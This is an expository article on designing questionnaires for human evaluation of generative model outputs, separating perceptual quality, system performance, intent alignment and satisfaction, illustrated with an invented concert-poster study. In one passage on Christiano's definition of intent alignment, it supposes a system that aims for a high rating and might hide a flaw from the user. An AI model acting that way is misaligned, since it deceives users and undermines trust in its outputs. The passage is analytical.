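# Human evaluation of generative model outputs: designing questionnaires and measuring whether an output matches what the user wanted

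## The four things people are asked to judge

Human evaluation of generative models means asking people to judge the text, images, audio or video that a model produces. Researchers use it to compare models, to find out whether a new tool helps its users, and to check automatic scoring methods. They usually give people a questionnaire and report a number, such as an average rating or the share of raters who preferred one output to another. The meaning of that number depends on what the raters thought they were judging. Someone might rate a picture 6 out of 7 because it looks good, because the software was quick and easy to steer, because the picture shows what they had in mind, or just because they came away satisfied.

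People have to do this judging because most requests to a generative model allow many acceptable answers. A program has no answer key for a metaphor about time, for example. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) sorted real chatbot queries with the help of a language model and identified 26,070 that allow many valid answers and 8,817 that allow one. They also had 25 people judge each item in a sample of answers, and these people often disagreed about which of two answers was better. Automatic judges matched the human ratings less closely on the answers people disagreed about.

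Researchers rely heavily on automatic scores, which are easy to compute, so people need to keep checking them. GenEval, a popular benchmark for image generators, uses an object detector and an image-text matching model to decide whether a picture contains what the prompt lists. When it came out, it matched human judgement on 83% of images. *GenEval 2* (Kamath, Chang and colleagues, 2025) gathered more than 23,000 new human annotations and found that the original benchmark gave one recent model a score of 75.4, while people gave it 93.1. That 17.7-point gap is much larger than the two or three points by which papers usually improve on earlier results. In one example, the detector failed to find the dining table in a newer model's picture of one. It was trained on photographs that usually show dining tables from above, with chairs or people around them.

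Newer scorers do better, though unevenly. *GenOlympiad* (2026) reports that its automatic protocol matched the majority pass-or-fail verdict of human annotators on 95.3% of 365 questions about generated images. A vision-language model's direct answers matched the majority on only 68.4% of 117 questions that require evidence from the picture. *Can AI Draw Science?* (2026), a benchmark for scientific figures, claims only that its automatic scores are internally consistent, because human experts have not yet rated the same figures. *Benchmarking Diversity in Image Generation via Attribute-Conditional Human Evaluation* (2025) calls human judgement the gold standard and notes that most earlier work on diversity metrics never compared the metrics with it.

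Human ratings are not automatically trustworthy. In *Human Evaluation*, a lecture on testing text generators, Reiter calls a poor human evaluation meaningless. *Toward Verifiable and Reproducible Human Evaluation for Text-to-Image Generation* (2023), Otani and colleagues' survey of 37 papers, found problems of reliability and transparency in how researchers run human evaluations. One source of trouble, which arises before any question of sample size or statistics, is treating several different judgements as one.

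### Four judgements that come apart

Perceptual quality is how good an output looks, sounds or reads, regardless of what the person asked for. System performance is how well the tool worked in use, including its speed, reliability, control and effort. Intent alignment is how well the output fits what the person wanted, including what the prompt left unsaid. Overall satisfaction is the person's summary judgement of the result and the experience together. Each is a construct, which is what a researcher sets out to measure with a question, as distinct from the resulting score. Intent alignment is the hardest to define, and *Adaptive Prompt Elicitation for Text-to-Image Generation* (Wen, Hegemann and colleagues, 2026) and *ToMigo* (2026), which describes a design tool, both report that no standard measure of it exists.

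Suppose someone wants a poster for a jazz night in a cellar bar and receives a superb painting of an orchestra in a concert hall. Perceptual quality is high and intent alignment is low. Raters need help to judge the two separately. *TIFA* (2023), which presents an automatic test of image generators, asked people "Does the image match the text?" on a scale from 1 to 5 and told them to ignore image quality. Kamath and colleagues asked raters two yes/no questions, one about the match with the prompt and one about quality. They needed only the first answer, but included the second question so that raters could give their opinion of the quality separately. Both studies measured prompt adherence, which is how far an output contains what the written prompt says. This is narrower than intent alignment. If the prompt had read only "a concert poster", the orchestra painting would have matched it but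 still not been what the person wanted.

A crude sketch with stick figures might instead show the trumpeter and the low ceiling exactly where the person wanted them. A stranger would rightly give it a low score for perceptual quality, but the person, who was planning a layout, would have what they need. Something similar happens with text. In *Evaluating Human-Language Model Interaction* (Lee, Srivastava and colleagues, 2022), people chatted with several language models of the time, including two versions of GPT-3. Users found the plainer version's replies sensible less often (89% against 94%) and felt emotional or social understanding in them less often (24% against 37%). But those replies were more often specific to what the user had just said (92% against 83%), and users were equally inclined to go on talking to either version. Lee and colleagues suspect that the specificity made up for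 the lower ratings, though they did not test this directly.

In a third case, a user gets the right picture on the twentieth try. A person who judges only the final output will miss the nineteen failures. Wen and colleagues found that people typing prompts into a text box needed 8.06 attempts on average to get an image that satisfied them, while people using a tool that asked them questions needed 4.88. One participant with the text box reported being "only about 65 percent satisfied" even though they had the image they were going for, because they could not refine it further. The output fit what this participant wanted, and the shortfall in satisfaction came from system performance.

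The most awkward case is a user who is satisfied with a faulty output. Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Is That Clear?*, found that people whose assistant first asked them clarifying questions were more satisfied with it. But when a plan broke one of their stated requirements, these people accepted it unchanged 52% of the time, compared with 39% for people who got no questions. Lee and colleagues found a milder mismatch with crosswords. Users rated one model as clearly the most helpful, but its help significantly improved their accuracy on only one puzzle out of five. A questionnaire can collect only perceived intent alignment, which is the user's own report of the fit. That report can be high when the fit is poor, because users can't report faults they haven't noticed.

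The four are still related. Satisfaction should rise with a better picture or a quicker tool, since it partly depends on them. But it is a mistake to infer one from another. For example, a user's satisfaction doesn't prove that the output met the request.

### From a construct to a score

Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2025) argue in *Position* that evaluating generative AI is the kind of measurement problem that social scientists have long had with concepts like ideology and democracy, which nobody can observe directly and people define differently. They adapt a four-level scheme from the political scientists Adcock and Collier. The first level is the "background concept", the whole loose cluster of meanings that people attach to a word. The researcher turns this into a "systematized concept", an explicit definition that includes which observable things count as signs of the concept. The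 third level is the measurement instruments, such as questionnaires, guidelines for raters and rules for combining answers. The fourth is the measurements themselves, which the researcher has to test before relying on them.

Their worked example is text that demeans social groups. The researcher chooses which groups to consider, then lists linguistic patterns that count as demeaning, such as likening a group to animals or to a disease. The instructions for annotators, who count these patterns in a sample of outputs, are written only after that. This order lets people dispute the definition separately from the instructions, and people who could never audit a scoring program can take part in the dispute about the definition. For example, members of the groups might point out that the list leaves out slurs.

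Wallach and colleagues say that machine-learning researchers tend to go straight from a loose concept to an instrument for measuring it. Two well-known benchmarks of stereotyping gave crowdworkers only a general definition, so the workers had to decide for themselves, for example, whether a factually true generalization counts as a stereotype. The same thing happens when a researcher shows raters two pictures and asks which is better. One rater takes "better" to mean prettier, another takes it to mean closer to the prompt, and the researcher adds their votes together. Wallach and colleagues answer the objection that existing evaluations more or less work by saying that this is no longer enough now that the systems are widely used. They concede that changing the habit will take a lot of work.

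In questionnaire research, an item is one question or statement. A Likert item is a statement that respondents rate by how much they agree or disagree, often on a scale from 1 to 7. For example, Zheng and colleagues used "I was satisfied with this assistant". Researchers often write several items for the same construct and combine the answers, so that odd wording in any one item matters less.

The mean opinion score is the average of the ratings that several people give to the same output. Researchers who study audio and video quality use it widely. It is easy to compute, but it hides disagreement. A picture rated by ten people gets a score of 3 out of 5 if they all give it 3, or if five give it 1 and five give it 5.

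Reliability is the extent to which repeating a measurement gives the same result. Manakhimova, Macketanz and Möller, in *Quality of Experience of German Machine Translation and Automatic Text Summarization*, ran their rating study twice, using a shorter questionnaire the second time. After they dropped outlying sentences, the two rounds correlated at about 0.8, where 1 would mean an identical ranking. Individual ratings are less stable than averages. Elangovan, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *ConSiDERS-The-Human Evaluation Framework*, cite research in which 65% of users changed their rating when they rated the same thing again after a short interval.

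Validity is the extent to which a score reflects the construct it is meant to measure. Highly reliable ratings can still be invalid. If every rater rewards polish when asked to judge "fit to the request", their ratings will agree closely but will measure polish rather than fit. Wallach and colleagues list seven kinds of evidence for validity, from whether a measure looks reasonable on its face to what happens once people act on the scores. They add that evidence gathered in one setting may not apply in another.

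### Whose rating, and of what

A first-person rating comes from the person whose request produced the output, and a third-party rating comes from someone who did not make the request. Third-party raters are often suitable for judging perceptual quality, and many of them can rate the same picture, which a mean opinion score requires. But each request has only one owner, so averaging first-person ratings means averaging over different people with different outputs. The result describes a tool and its users more than any single picture. Lee and colleagues found that the two perspectives can diverge even on the same task. In text summarization, the people who had worked with the models judged the models' performance differently from outside annotators. Users may overlook errors that outsiders would catch, but outsiders have to guess what the user wanted.

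Judging an output is also a different task from judging a tool. Bylinskii, Herman and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Better User Studies in Computer Graphics and Vision*, call the two output evaluation and interface evaluation. Raters can evaluate outputs by looking at finished pictures without using the software, but to evaluate an interface people have to use the tool on a task, and everything around the model then affects the result. Reiter describes a system that drafted notes of medical consultations, which doctors then corrected. In real use it cut the average time spent on a note by 9%, but correction time depends on the interface and the doctors' training and routine as well as the quality of the drafts, so the figure does not measure the quality of the text alone.

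Asking people how well a tool works does not replace watching them use it. Elangovan and colleagues recount an old experiment in which participants preferred a two-level menu, although a one-level menu was much faster and led to fewer errors. The difference between preference and performance is easy to miss because the international standard defines usability to include effectiveness, efficiency and satisfaction, so a single "usability score" can mix what people achieved with how they felt about it. Bylinskii and colleagues consider a perfunctory study worse than none, so they also advise researchers to ask whether a study is needed at all.

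### An invented study of concert posters

The running example is an invented study in which a research team recruits 128 people to make one concert poster each. Sixty-four of them, chosen at random, use tool A, a plain text box where they type a prompt, look at the picture, and change the prompt if they wish. The other 64 use tool B, which asks questions before it generates anything, such as whether the poster should show the musicians or the venue. Before seeing any output, each person writes down five requirements. One participant might list the band's name spelt correctly, the date, a cellar bar, no more than three colours, and a late-night, slightly shabby mood. A stranger could easily check the first four against the finished poster, but the mood would be harder to judge.

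Afterward, the participants rate the poster and the tool, and raters who made no posters judge the pictures. The team also logs attempts and time. In the terms of Wallach and colleagues, the background concept is everything people might mean by getting the poster they wanted, and one possible systematized concept is the number of written requirements the poster meets. That definition is explicit and checkable, but it leaves out anything the person wanted and did not write down.

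The closest real study, by Wen and colleagues, also had 128 participants and compared a text box with a tool that asks questions. It used eight kinds of design task, including posters. Ratings of perceived alignment, summed over four seven-point scales, were 19.8% higher with the questioning tool, or about 0.9 of a point on each scale. A standard workload questionnaire showed no significant difference between the groups. The alignment scales included how well people could instruct the tool and how far it helped them envision a result, so the 19.8% increase seems to reflect the tool's support at least as much as the fit of the final picture. Wen and colleagues encouraged participants to think about the outcome they wanted before they began, whereas the invented study has them write it down so that an outsider can compare the poster with it.

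## What intent means and how to record it

In the invented poster study, people write down what they want before they see any output. The team first has to decide what counts as "what they want". It might be the words of the prompt, the requirements the person had but did not type, the purpose the poster serves, or what the person would choose after seeing some alternatives. A poster can do well on one of these and badly on another.

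### One prompt and four targets

Suppose a participant types "a poster for a jazz night in a cellar bar, with a trumpeter". If the target is the literal prompt, a poster passes when it announces a jazz night and shows a cellar bar and a trumpeter. A stranger can check this, and studies of prompt adherence measure it. But a poster with no date can also pass, because the prompt doesn't mention one.

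The date, the band's name and a trumpet that looks like a trumpet are all unstated requirements. The participant knew about the date and perhaps thought it too obvious to type, but would think about the trumpet only if it came out wrong. *What Prompts Don't Say* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) defines underspecification as the omission of essential requirements from a prompt, so that several valid but inconsistent outputs remain possible. In its example, a developer's instructions for a travel chatbot cover tone and budget but not visas, and a traveller who follows the chatbot's advice may discover at the border that they need one. Other unstated requirements are cultural expectations, which the CulturalFrames benchmark covers.

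Models meet some requirements that the prompt leaves out. Yang and colleagues drew up 60 plausible requirements for three text tasks and tested three models from 2024 and early 2025 on prompts that each omitted half of the requirements for the task. In 41.1% of cases, the model met a missing requirement more than 98% of the time. The figure was 70.7% for requirements about format, but only 22.9% for conditional ones, such as warning about the weather. These defaults were also fragile. After one update, GPT-4o was 48% less likely to produce skimmable text when the prompt didn't ask for it. A tool that meets its users' unstated wishes may therefore stop doing so after a model update, even if nobody changes the prompts.

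The poster's purpose is to fill a bar on a Thursday night, but it could meet all five of the participant's written requirements and still be too dark to read from across the street. The participant might not notice, because they are viewing it up close on a bright screen. Counting the people who turned up would test the purpose directly, but few studies could do this, and attendance depends on much besides the poster.

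The fourth meaning of intent is what the participant would endorse after seeing alternatives. If they saw a version with no musicians, just large lettering and a drawing of stairs going down, they might say that this is what they were after, and that the trumpeter was only the first thing that came to mind. This may be the closest of the four to what people mean by "what I really wanted", but it is also the least stable, because it depends on which alternatives the researcher shows.

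In Wallach and colleagues' terms, each target is a different systematized concept. Intent alignment covers more than the literal prompt, but that leaves three candidate targets, so researchers have to state which one their study measures.

### The same pictures for different uses

*Understanding Subjectivity through the Lens of Motivational Context in Model-Generated Image Satisfaction* (Dutta, Chen and colleagues, 2024) examines how much purpose matters to ratings. The researchers took 1,338 prompts from a public collection and generated four pictures from each. Nine raters, in three groups of three, judged on a scale from 1 to 4 how well the pictures would serve as an illustration for a presentation, a phone background or a T-shirt graphic. Each group rated a given prompt's pictures for only one use, and the uses rotated between groups, so every prompt was rated for all three uses but by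 different people. The researchers treat the assigned use as a stand-in for a user's intent because following each user individually was impractical.

They measured agreement with a version of Krippendorff's alpha, on which 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. Within each use, they compared each rater with the average of the others. Agreement was 0.347 for phone backgrounds, 0.436 for presentations and 0.447 for T-shirts. Agreement between the average ratings for different uses was 0.293 for T-shirts and phone backgrounds, 0.302 for phone backgrounds and presentations, and 0.458 for presentations and T-shirts. In one passage they interpret these figures backwards, as if a high value meant more subjectivity. The same picture of a hedgehog got ratings of 1, 3 and 2 as a phone background and 4, 3 and 3 on a T-shirt.

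Dutta and colleagues' figures support a weaker claim than their conclusion that purpose significantly affects how people rate an image. Ratings for presentations and for T-shirts agreed with each other about as well as raters agreed within either use, so there is little sign that purpose mattered for that pair. Ratings for phone backgrounds agreed less with the other two, but raters also agreed least among themselves about phone backgrounds, and inconsistent ratings will agree poorly with any others. Differences in personal taste about wallpaper could produce the low figures without any effect of purpose. With three people per group, one rater with unusual taste can also shift a result noticeably. Dutta and colleagues acknowledge that the study had no condition in which raters judged the pictures without a stated use. It would also help to have the same people rate the same pictures for two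 uses, some days apart.

The raters' explanations are more informative than the agreement scores. Three raters were asked to judge an image for the prompt "a t-shirt with Carpe Diem written on it" as a T-shirt graphic, but they judged different things. One gave it a 2 because the image was distorted, another gave it a 3 because it matched the prompt, and the third gave it a 1 because the words were missing.

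### Christiano's sense of the term

AI safety researchers use "intent alignment" for a different property. In 2018, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano proposed that an AI is aligned with its operator if it is trying to do what the operator wants. He gave the same definition in a 2021 interview on the podcast AXRP, where his stereotypical bad case was a system working at cross purposes to humanity because it wants the world to contain a lot of paperclips. In a questionnaire study, intent alignment means how well an output fits what a person wanted, whatever the system was trying to do.

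Each can occur without the other. A system might try to make the poster the participant wants but fail because it takes "jazz night" to mean a black-tie gala. Christiano would still call that system aligned, because his definition allows for misunderstandings and ignorance of the operator's preferences. A system could also produce the right poster while aiming for something else, such as a high rating. As long as the best way to get a high rating is to make the poster the participant wants, both aims lead to the same poster and the same score. To distinguish the aims, an investigator would need cases where they call for different outputs, such as when the system could either fix a flaw or hide it from the user.

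An output may match what the user wanted without the model having aimed for that. Yang and colleagues suspect that models meet many unstated format requirements because training has already built in those habits. A model that opens every report with a summary will please a user who wanted one, but the match is weak evidence that it was trying to. It is also unclear what "trying" means for an image generator. A good match therefore doesn't answer Christiano's question, and from here on the term refers only to fit.

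### From a goal to a prompt

People often know roughly what they want but type something that doesn't convey it. *Bridging the Gulf of Envisioning* (Subramonyam, Pea and colleagues, 2023; published at a conference in 2024) describes three reasons for this. It builds on the design researcher Donald Norman's distinction between the difficulty of getting a machine to do something (the "gulf of execution") and the difficulty of interpreting what it did (the "gulf of evaluation"). Designers of ordinary software could largely take the user's intention for granted, since someone who clicks the bold button wants bold text. With a language model, the user has to form the intention in some detail and put it into words. The paper calls the distance between an initial intention and an effective prompt the "gulf of envisioning".

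Their example is a person who types "Write a toast for Taylor". The capability gap is not knowing how to set up the task so that the model can do it. To summarise two pages in one, for example, somebody has to decide which points to keep, and most people have never spelled out how they make such decisions. The instruction gap is the difficulty of wording a request even when the idea is clear. The person may know that the toast is for a retirement party, that Taylor is their best friend and plays golf, and that five minutes is long enough, but still not find the words that produce a warm toast rather than a sentimental one. The intentionality gap is not knowing what to expect from the output. Normally a person would plan a toast, write it and then judge it. With a model, they start by judging, without having worked out what a good toast for Taylor would contain, so they have little to compare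 the result with.

The paper is theoretical, drawing on cognitive science and an analysis of existing interfaces, and doesn't test how often each gap occurs. Other work is consistent with parts of it. For the instruction gap, Park, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Gulfs in UI Generation through Semantic Guidance*, point out that a designer who asks for a "trustworthy" web page might mean blue colours, traditional lettering or more white space. *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (2025) cites an experiment in which people were given a complete instruction to pass on through a chat window. They conveyed all of it only 34% of the time, even though they didn't have to work out what they wanted. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026), a review, still lists the gulf of envisioning as a core challenge, and Wen and colleagues based their questions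 about alignment on the three gaps.

The intentionality gap is the most troublesome for study designers. The other two mostly make outputs worse, which users can notice and report. But Subramonyam and colleagues expect people with no benchmark of their own to rely too much on the model and stop checking the output against their goals. If so, participants with the vaguest intentions may give some of the highest ratings, because they have few expectations for the output to miss. Ratings alone don't let a researcher distinguish these participants from those who got what they wanted.

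### Making intent observable

A written brief, like the five requirements in the poster study, is the most direct remedy, but it has much the same gaps as a prompt. *ToMigo* asked people to imagine commissioning a birthday invitation from a graphic designer, to upload three pictures as inspiration, and to explain what the designer should take from each. The 99 usable answers ranged from the single word "colors" to full paragraphs. One person used "brightness" to mean how vivid the colours were, and another used it to mean how light the picture was. The pictures helped to show which meaning was intended, so it makes sense to let participants attach images to a brief.

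Writing a brief also affects the writer, because listing five requirements involves some of the planning that ordinary users skip. In the invented study, this could shrink the difference between the tools, since the questions in tool B are supposed to prompt the same kind of thinking. One way to avoid this is to use intentions that people already have. In *GenTune* (2025), a study of a tool for refining images, environment designers first described recent projects of their own and then recreated two or three of them with the tool. However, a designer who has finished a project already knows what the result looks like, and people writing a prompt usually don't.

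A target image removes the uncertainty about what the participant wants. The researcher shows a picture, the participant tries to reproduce it, and a program scores the similarity. *Prompt Adaptation as a Dynamic Complement in Generative AI Systems* (Jahani, Manning and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment of this kind, run in December 2023 with 1,893 people, 15 target images and three versions of OpenAI's image generators. Each person made at least ten attempts. The researchers scored similarity using CLIP, a neural network that turns a picture into a list of numbers so that similar pictures get similar lists.

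Because many people shared each target, Jahani and colleagues could average their results and find out where an improvement came from. People using DALL-E 3 got closer to the target than people using the older DALL-E 2. Running the DALL-E 2 users' prompts through DALL-E 3 produced 51% of that gain, and the rest came from people adapting their prompts to the newer model. In one condition, a language model silently rewrote people's prompts, usually by adding detail. This moved the images further from the target and erased 58% of the gain from DALL-E 3.

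The drawback of a target image is that participants never have to decide what they want. This removes the intentionality gap, so the task mainly tests how well they describe pictures. *AtelierEval* (2026), a recent assessment of people's and models' prompting, tells participants that its reproduction task tests visual analysis and technical vocabulary. A tool that helps people work out what they want would show little benefit in such a study.

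Similarity scores also treat everything in the target as equally wanted. *Offline Evaluation of Set-Based Text-to-Image Generation* (Arabzadeh, Diaz and He, 2024) uses two sets of descriptions of the same photographs. One photograph has a short caption about a herd of cows on a grassy hillside and a longer description that also mentions a tree and some mountains. Whether a generated picture without the tree is a failure depends on which description matches what the user wanted. Results also depend on the choice of score. When Wen and colleagues tested their tool on poster designs, with a language model playing the user, it improved one similarity score by 83.7% over the original prompts and another by 8.6%. *PromptCharm* (2024), which had 12 people replicate target images, used yet another measure, so its results are hard to compare with those of Jahani and colleagues.

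With an assigned scenario, the researcher describes a situation and fixes some constraints, leaving the rest open. Zheng and colleagues, for instance, had people choose earbuds for cycling that let in surrounding sound, charged by USB-C and could be returned after opening. The researcher knows exactly which requirements apply and can check every output against them. But participants are working to someone else's requirements. Someone who will never wear the earbuds has little reason to care whether they can be returned, and may forget a constraint they would remember when shopping for themselves. A participant who accepts a faulty output may have missed the fault or may not have minded it.

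Park and colleagues combined an assigned task with a free one. Using each of two tools, fourteen designers, engineers and product managers made one screen from detailed requirements and another from their own ideas. The assigned task tests how precisely people can express a given intent. The free task is closer to ordinary use, but it has no set requirements to check the result against.

Asking users to rank their requirements lets the score reflect which ones matter most. Suppose the poster participant ranks the band's name first, then the date, the cellar bar, the mood and the limit of three colours. A poster that only misspells the name and a poster that only uses a fourth colour would each meet four requirements out of five, or 80%. If the requirements are weighted in order, from five points for the first to one for the last, the first poster scores 10 out of 15 (67%) and the second scores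 14 out of 15 (93%). These scores are more sensible, but the researcher invented the weights. The participant said that the name matters more than the colours, not that it matters five times as much, and a poster with the wrong name may be worthless even if it meets every other requirement.

People also rank requirements badly in the abstract. *iRULER* (2026), which presents a tool for revising text against user-written criteria, reports that participants found logical flaws in their own criteria once they applied them to real writing samples. A ranking also leaves out requirements that the person hasn't thought of, which may be important. Yang and colleagues mention that a travel chatbot should not suggest dangerous activities. Few travellers would list that requirement, but they would rank it first if the chatbot violated it.

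An interview afterwards can bring out requirements like these and reveal why someone gave a low rating, but it comes too late to record what they wanted at the start. Subramonyam and colleagues warn that people fixate on the first solution they see and then look for small improvements to it. A participant who has spent fifteen minutes with a picture of a trumpeter may sincerely report having wanted a trumpeter all along. Interviews are more useful for explaining a mismatch between an earlier brief and a final rating, provided the interviewer has the brief at hand.

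### Intent that forms during use

All of these methods except the interview assume that there is an intent to record before the work begins. Many researchers doubt this. *Conversations in Space* (2026) summarises earlier work in which goals emerged through interaction instead of being complete from the start. In *DiscoverLLM*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) describe a user who asks for a personal essay about a hard lesson. The user finds the first draft's neutral tone wrong but can't say why and, when asked, doesn't know what tone they would like. The next draft is too emotional and the one after it too distant. The user realises only after several more turns that they want something restrained but revealing, so they could not have put this in a brief at the start.

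Kim and colleagues turn the idea into a simple model. Let Iₜ be the set of requirements the user has formed by turn t of a conversation. The set can only grow:

I₀ ⊆ I₁ ⊆ … ⊆ I_T

At each turn, the user can request only refinements they have already thought of. They would also accept some that haven't occurred to them, and they can request one of these once the model's response asks about it directly or shows an example of it. For example, someone who knows they want a pet in their poem but hasn't thought of a cat can't answer the question "what type of pet?", though they may recognise a cat as what they want when they see one.

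The model leaves out people who change their minds, so Kim and colleagues checked how often that happened. They had 75 people write a story, a poem or an essay with a chatbot over at least eight turns, and found a genuine reversal of preference in only 4 of the 75 conversations. This suggests that an early brief is usually incomplete but seldom wrong. However, the participants were paid to do short writing tasks and had little reason to reconsider their preferences. People might well change their minds more often when working on something of their own, such as a kitchen redesign. The conversations also wouldn't show any reversal that a participant never typed.

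It is harder to tell whether a user has discovered a new requirement or is reacting to whatever the model produced. *Who Validates the Validators?* (2024), a study of people grading language model outputs, found that participants needed criteria to grade outputs but also had to grade outputs to work out their criteria. It calls the resulting changes "criteria drift". *Designing Staged Evaluation Workflows for LLMs* (2024) compared criteria that people set before and after seeing outputs. Some kinds of criteria became less common afterwards, possibly because the outputs had narrowed people's attention. Language models that wrote criteria also tended to base them on the output they were shown, and the study raises the question of how much of the apparent drift is genuine.

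Wen and colleagues describe a participant who began with a 21-word description of a bedroom and, after six rounds of pictures and questions, had a 160-word prompt that included pastel murals, pop art and lighting under the furniture. They see this as the participant discovering preferences, which may be right. But the tool wrote the longer prompt from options that the participant mostly picked from a menu, and picking the best of five ceiling finishes doesn't show that the person cared about the ceiling.

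A practical solution is to record intent before the first output and again at the end, and to keep both versions. The work on *ToMigo* uses separate studies for fit with people's initial goals and fit as their ideas develop. In the poster study, one procedure could cover both. After finishing, each participant sees their five original requirements again, marks each one as unchanged, changed or dropped, and adds any new ones. Outside raters then check the poster against the original and revised lists.

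The way a participant's requirements change can help show why they changed. If a participant adds a requirement that their own poster fails to meet, they have probably learned something about what they want, since they gain nothing by inventing it. If every new requirement matches something already in the poster, the participant may just be describing the poster. A dropped requirement is suspicious if the tool couldn't satisfy it.

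Suppose tool B beats tool A on the revised lists but not on the original ones. Either tool B's questions helped people find out what they wanted, or the questions led them to want what the tool could draw. To help separate these explanations, the team could use tool A to make two or three more posters from each participant's original list, then ask the participant to choose among these and their own poster without saying which tool made which. The comparison wouldn't be blind, because participants would recognise their own poster, and some would favour it because they had worked on it. But if many of tool B's users preferred a poster made from their original list, it would be hard to argue that the revised list was what they had wanted all along.

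## Writing questions that keep the four judgements apart

After a participant has written down what they want and made a poster, the researcher has to ask what they think of it. The question "Is the poster good?" would mix all four judgements in one answer. Keeping them apart depends mostly on wording, and published questionnaires often fail to do so, including one that another team has reused.

### From definition to item

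The researcher should begin by writing down what each construct includes and excludes. The exclusions matter most, because raters will otherwise settle borderline cases in their own ways. *KnowVis* (2026), a benchmark that tests whether generated images reflect facts about the world, has unusually clear exclusions. Its raters score image quality from 1 to 5 and must not lower the score for a factual error alone, without a separate visual fault such as blurring or two solid objects passing through each other. Aesthetics covers visual appeal within the intended kind of picture. Whether the image follows a style the prompt explicitly requested counts towards a different score. For overall satisfaction, raters must judge the image as a whole rather than simply average the other scores. A serious error can dominate this score when the task depends on factual accuracy, but good presentation can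 partly make up for a small error in a more open-ended picture.

The same rule determines how to score lettering errors, which are common in posters. If the band's name appears in crisp lettering with one letter wrong, the poster loses marks for intent alignment but not for perceptual quality. If the letters merge, it loses marks for both. System performance covers waiting, failed attempts and difficulty changing a detail, but not how the finished poster looks. Perceived intent alignment includes wishes the participant never typed, but not beauty or ease of use. Its definition must also specify a point in time, because "what I wanted" could mean the wish at the start or at the end.

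Each construct then needs several items that all fit its definition. In *DuetUI*, Xu, Xiang and colleagues (2026) had 24 people use an AI tool that builds an interface around an everyday task, such as planning a weekend trip. They sensibly wrote separate questionnaires about the task, the interface and the AI, but the one on satisfaction with the interface includes "I perceive the user interface as novel". Someone who is delighted with a familiar-looking interface would have to disagree, which would lower their satisfaction score. It helps to check every draft item by imagining someone who is high on the construct and considering whether they could reasonably disagree with the item.

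Every item should name what it is about, such as this poster, the tool or the whole session. It is easy to leave this unclear in items about intent. In *Evaluating Generative AI in the Lab*, Park, Dillmann and colleagues (2026) draw guidelines from four of their own studies, two with in-car voice assistants and two with image tools for designers. They suggest asking "Did the result match your intent?", which is about the output, and also offer the statement "I felt the system understood what I meant", which is about the tool. Both are useful, but their answers can differ, because a tool might list all the right requirements and then draw them badly, or produce the right poster by luck. In one of the studies, participants sometimes rated the same image differently depending on whether they believed the tool had understood their intent, so an item that doesn't specify the output or the tool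 will probably measure both.

An item should also measure only one thing. In *AI Chains* (2021), a study of a tool for linking several language-model prompts together, participants rated a statement that combined "I'm satisfied with my final results" with "they met the task goal". Someone who is satisfied with a poster that breaks one of their requirements can't answer such an item accurately, and Zheng and colleagues found that such people are common.

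Park and colleagues adapted the *AI Chains* questionnaire, including its "match goal" rating, to compare their tool for generating interfaces with an ordinary chat window. They added ratings that separate the stages more cleanly, such as how well people could express their intent, how well the system reflected it, and how easy the result was to modify. On a scale from 1 to 7, their tool scored 2.29 points higher on ease of modification and 0.78 higher on matching the goal. A single combined rating would have hidden the difference between these gains. It makes sense that the bigger gain was in handling the tool, since both tools used the same underlying generator.

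A semicolon or the word "and" can be a sign that a question asks two things at once. Xu and colleagues asked people in a single question whether the AI was predictable and, after a semicolon, whether they were unconcerned about unexpected actions. Someone whose AI predictably books the wrong hotel could agree with the first part and still be concerned.

Finally, the items should mix positive and negative wording, because some people tend to agree with whatever they read. If every item is positive, these people get high scores on all four constructs, which then look more closely related than they are. Researchers reverse the negative items before averaging, so on a scale from 1 to 7 an answer of x becomes 8 − x. If someone answers 6 to both "This poster is what I want" and "Something I want is missing from this poster", their scores after reversal are 6 and 2. These average to 4, the midpoint,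 which is a fair score because the two answers contradict each other.

Hurried readers miss the word "not", so a negative item is safer if it describes a fault ("is missing") than if it negates a virtue ("does not include"). The positive and negative versions of an item also have to describe opposite ends of the same quality, or averaging them will combine two different judgements.

### What raters see, and when

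What a rater should see depends on what they are judging. *T2I-Eval-R1* (2025), which describes an automatic evaluator for generated images, writes the difference as a formula. For perceptual quality, the evaluator E receives the image I, the dimension to judge D and the scoring guidelines G. For alignment, it also receives the prompt P:

Perceptual quality: E(I, D, G)

Alignment with the prompt: E(P, I, D, G)

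The same inputs make sense for human raters. Someone rating perceptual quality seldom needs the prompt, and seeing it may lead them to score a good-looking picture lower because it lacks something the prompt asked for. Someone rating intent alignment needs more than the prompt, so they have to be the user or see the user's written brief.

Christodoulou and Kuhlmann-Jørgensen (2024), in *Finding the Subjective Truth*, asked about preference, coherence and alignment separately. They showed pairs of images from four generators to 144,292 people and collected over two million votes. For preference, they asked "Which image do you prefer?" For coherence, they asked which image could more easily be real and contained fewer strange or impossible details. They hid the prompt for both questions because they considered it irrelevant. For alignment, they asked which image better reflected the caption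 and showed the prompt word by word above the images. Each sitting had at most three comparisons, all on the same criterion.

The rankings differed by question. Stable Diffusion came last of the four on preference and alignment but second on coherence. DALL-E 3 came a close second on alignment and last on coherence.

The coherence result shows a danger of hiding the prompt. For the prompt "A pizza cooking an oven", Christodoulou and Kuhlmann-Jørgensen point out that DALL-E 3 drew the pizza doing the cooking, while most of the other models ignored that part. A rater who hasn't seen the prompt and must choose the picture more plausible to exist will surely choose the ordinary pizza. DALL-E 3's last place may therefore partly reflect how literally it followed strange prompts, though the study didn't test this. The question also combines plausibility with the absence of visual defects, but a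 painting of a dragon can be flawless and still implausible. It would be better to ask only about visual defects and to give examples that nobody would request, such as smeared faces.

The posters raise a similar problem. One participant wanted a slightly shabby mood, and an outside rater who knows nothing about the picture might mistake deliberate scuff marks for a fault. The team can tell raters that the images are posters for small music events without showing them anyone's requirements. This is roughly what *KnowVis* means by judging appeal within the intended form.

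Raters' answers to one question can also affect their answers to another. *Imagen 3*, Google's report on its image generator, had raters judge each of five aspects independently so that they would not conflate them. *PreviewDiff* (2026), a paper on improving image and video generators, was less careful and had its nine raters choose the best of three outputs for "style" and for "content" in the same task. The instructions said that content covered correctness to the prompt, the priority of objects over backgrounds, consistency, "etc.", so the raters had to complete the definition themselves.

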